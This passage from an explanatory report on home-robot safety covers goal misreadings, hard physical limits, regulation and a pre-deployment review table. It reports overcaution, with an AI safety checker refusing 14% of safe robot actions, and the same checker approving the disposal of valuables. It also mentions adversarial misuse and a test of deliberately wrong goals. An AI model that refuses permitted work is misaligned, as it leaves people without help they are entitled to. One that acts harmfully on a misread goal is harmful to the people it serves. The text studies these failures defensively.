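An assistant may also recognise a risk but fail to handle it. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tested sixteen models on whether they chose the right kind of response, identified the risk and proposed a workable way to handle it. It found a gap between judging a risk correctly and handling it feasibly. For instance, a robot might recognise that a bath is too hot, then try to pull the plug out with a hand that can't go in water.

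### How much should "safe" cover?

Roboticists have traditionally defined safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of certain physical states, such as a collision. Sinha and colleagues argue that this is too narrow for robots that do many different jobs. A robot that serves peanuts to someone with an allergy can harm them without hitting them or using excessive force. The danger depends on what the food is and who eats it, and the harm may come long after the robot has let go of the plate.

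They propose a three-part taxonomy. Contextual hazards include collisions and situations like the one with the peanuts. Misalignment covers behaviour that goes against people's values even though the user meant well, and adversarial actors are people who misuse or attack the robot. The taxonomy also includes robots that merely feel unsafe because people can't predict what the robots will do. They think developers should address all of this when choosing training data and hardware, instead of adding safety to a finished robot.

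Sinha and colleagues acknowledge one large advantage of the narrow definition. Engineers can write down the forbidden physical states and use mathematical methods to give strong assurances that a robot avoids them. But nobody can list every situation in which a harmless object becomes dangerous. If safety also includes rude gestures and offensive drawings, as in their taxonomy, it becomes harder to say what engineers would have to prove to show that a robot is safe. A sensible compromise is to use the wide definition to decide what to test and the narrow one for guarantees.

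### Limits that hold whatever the robot infers

Hard limits are useful because they don't depend on the robot's understanding. A thermostatic valve that never lets bath water exceed, say, 43 °C would prevent the scald in all four rows of the first table. Suppose the robot misreads the request in 1% of baths and the valve fails in one bath in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide in one bath in 10 million. If the robot's own model sets the limit instead, the same misunderstanding can make the robot both misread the request and set the limit too high.

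Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The comparison works only if the layers really do have different weaknesses. For contact with people, the lowest layer is made up of limits on speed and force, plus the separation distance used in industry. Google DeepMind (2025) describes connecting its models to controllers that avoid collisions, limit contact forces and keep a mobile robot stable.

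An AI model that checks each action is a weaker substitute. *HazardArena* (2026) tested two such models, which saw the scene and the planned action and could allow or refuse it. The larger one caught 83% of unsafe scenes but refused 14% of safe ones. If a robot planned 1,000 actions in a day, ten of them unsafe, the model would stop about eight of the unsafe actions and about 137 harmless ones, so people might well switch it off. It correctly refused to let a robot bring a metal utensil near a power socket but allowed a robot to throw away valuables because it judged this to be harmless.

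Hard limits have drawbacks too. A robot that can push only gently may be unable to hold up a resident who feels dizzy, as the therapist wanted. Designers may need separate limits for pushing against a person and bearing her weight. Limits on force and speed also don't prevent harm from peanuts or bleach. Rules about particular objects can help with known dangers, but only if the robot can detect them. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot without a sense of smell can't tell that milk has gone off before serving it.

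### How many people have been hurt

The research on goal-inferring helpers documents no injury traced to a misread goal, but this is not evidence that such injuries don't happen. The concern rests mainly on simulations, interviews, imagined examples and the reasonable argument that a machine able to lift a kettle can pour it in the wrong place.

Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. They list misspecified goals, hardware faults and a lack of understanding of the situation as possible causes of accidental harm, but don't say how many injuries each caused. Sinha and colleagues mention a real household incident from 2020, in which a robot vacuum cleaner recorded a woman on the toilet. This seriously invaded her privacy, but it didn't physically injure her and isn't a clear case of a misread goal.

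Jindal and colleagues note that data on accidents caused by physical AI are scarce, and argue that waiting for more would result in enormous harm to people. Ordinary injury records would be of limited use anyway. Each record in the hospital data behind ASIMOV-2.0 contains a short narrative, diagnostic codes and demographic information. A record might include the fact that a robot spilled hot tea on someone, but it couldn't show whether the robot had misjudged what the person wanted or lost its grip.

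Short trials without injuries are only weak evidence of safety. If nobody is hurt in n days of use, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/n per day, at 95% confidence. If ten homes each used a helper for 100 days without an injury, for a total of 1,000 days, the true rate could still be as high as about three injuries per 1,000 days, or about one per home per year.

More evidence about goal errors may come as robots spread. Rachman and colleagues cite about 2,500 humanoid robots shipped in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. To learn about these errors from accidents, investigators will need records of what goal each robot had inferred, as well as what it did.

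### Rules for robots in the home

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, while the main standard for industrial robots excludes home robots. The 2014 edition applies to robots that fetch and carry, physically support people, or transport them. The hazards it requires manufacturers to consider include incorrect autonomous decisions and actions, so a misread goal falls within its scope.

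In the EU, a home robot can fall under the rules for both machinery and AI. The 2023 Machinery Regulation is due to replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine that needs an outside assessment. A model that stops the robot near people fits the definition of a safety component more easily than one that infers what someone wants for breakfast, although an error in either could injure a person.

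Perlo and colleagues find the overlap between the two laws confusing. They also argue that current rules for robots are poorly suited to highly autonomous systems that learn continuously. A helper that retrains every five days, like the ones in Patel and Chernova's experiment, soon differs from the version an inspector tested. Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification, along with clearer rules on who is liable.

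For now, some developers restrict how customers may use their models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury. Running a bath for a frail resident would seem to fall under this restriction.

### Reviewing a helper before it acts

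Designers can look for dangerous misreadings before a helper enters a home:

1. For each thing the helper can do, list the ways it could plausibly misunderstand what someone wants. Include the partner and other people in the home in this discussion.
2. Rate how severe the result would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether someone would notice in time to stop it.
3. Decide whether the helper may act on its inference or must wait, ask, act more slowly or refuse.
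4. Where the result would be severe and irreversible, add a physical limit that works even if the inference is wrong.
5. Give the helper the wrong goals on purpose, first in a simulator, and record the worst thing it does before someone stops it.

The table applies the first three steps to some of the cases above.

| Plausible misreading | Severity | Reversible? | Noticed in time? | Required response |
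|---|---|---|---|---|
| It brings plates to the wrong table | low | yes | yes | act, or hand them over |
| It thinks she has finished with her grabber | moderate | only with help | perhaps not | wait until she has left the room, then ask |
| It takes "toasty" to mean very hot | severe | no | perhaps not | ask, and cap the temperature |
| It thinks a resident has noticed it approaching | severe if she falls | no | no | slow down, signal and keep its distance |
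| It treats "clean the kitchen" as permission to mix cleaners | severe | no | perhaps not | refuse to mix them |
| It keeps turning on a light she would rather reach herself | low each time, but it adds up | slowly | hardly | ask her, and review the answer regularly |

Engineers often multiply ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection into a single score, but this can hide the worst cases. On scales from 1 to 10, a rare burn rated 10, 1 and 2 scores 20, while a misplaced plate rated 2, 5 and 3 scores 30 and would look more urgent. A severe, irreversible result should therefore trigger a strict response whatever its total score.

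The threshold rule also implies that the robot should ask. If the right bath saves the resident the equivalent of 20 steps and a scald is as bad as 10,000 extra steps, the robot would need to be 99.8% sure before acting on its guess. Few inferences from a vague word like "toasty" could justify that much confidence. But the review shouldn't require a question for everything. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots that defer to people too readily can overwhelm them, and someone who has answered 50 questions about plates may not listen carefully to the one about the bath.

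ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark listed in Google DeepMind's *Evals*, tests whether AI agents controlling robots refuse tasks that break the rules, stop the robot when a person comes too close, withhold tasks the robot is unlikely to manage, and ask for help with ambiguous instructions.

The deliberately wrong goals in the last step should be ones the helper might infer. Random goals, like those in *Watch-And-Help*, would seldom produce a plausible misreading, such as running a scalding bath for someone who asked for a warm one.
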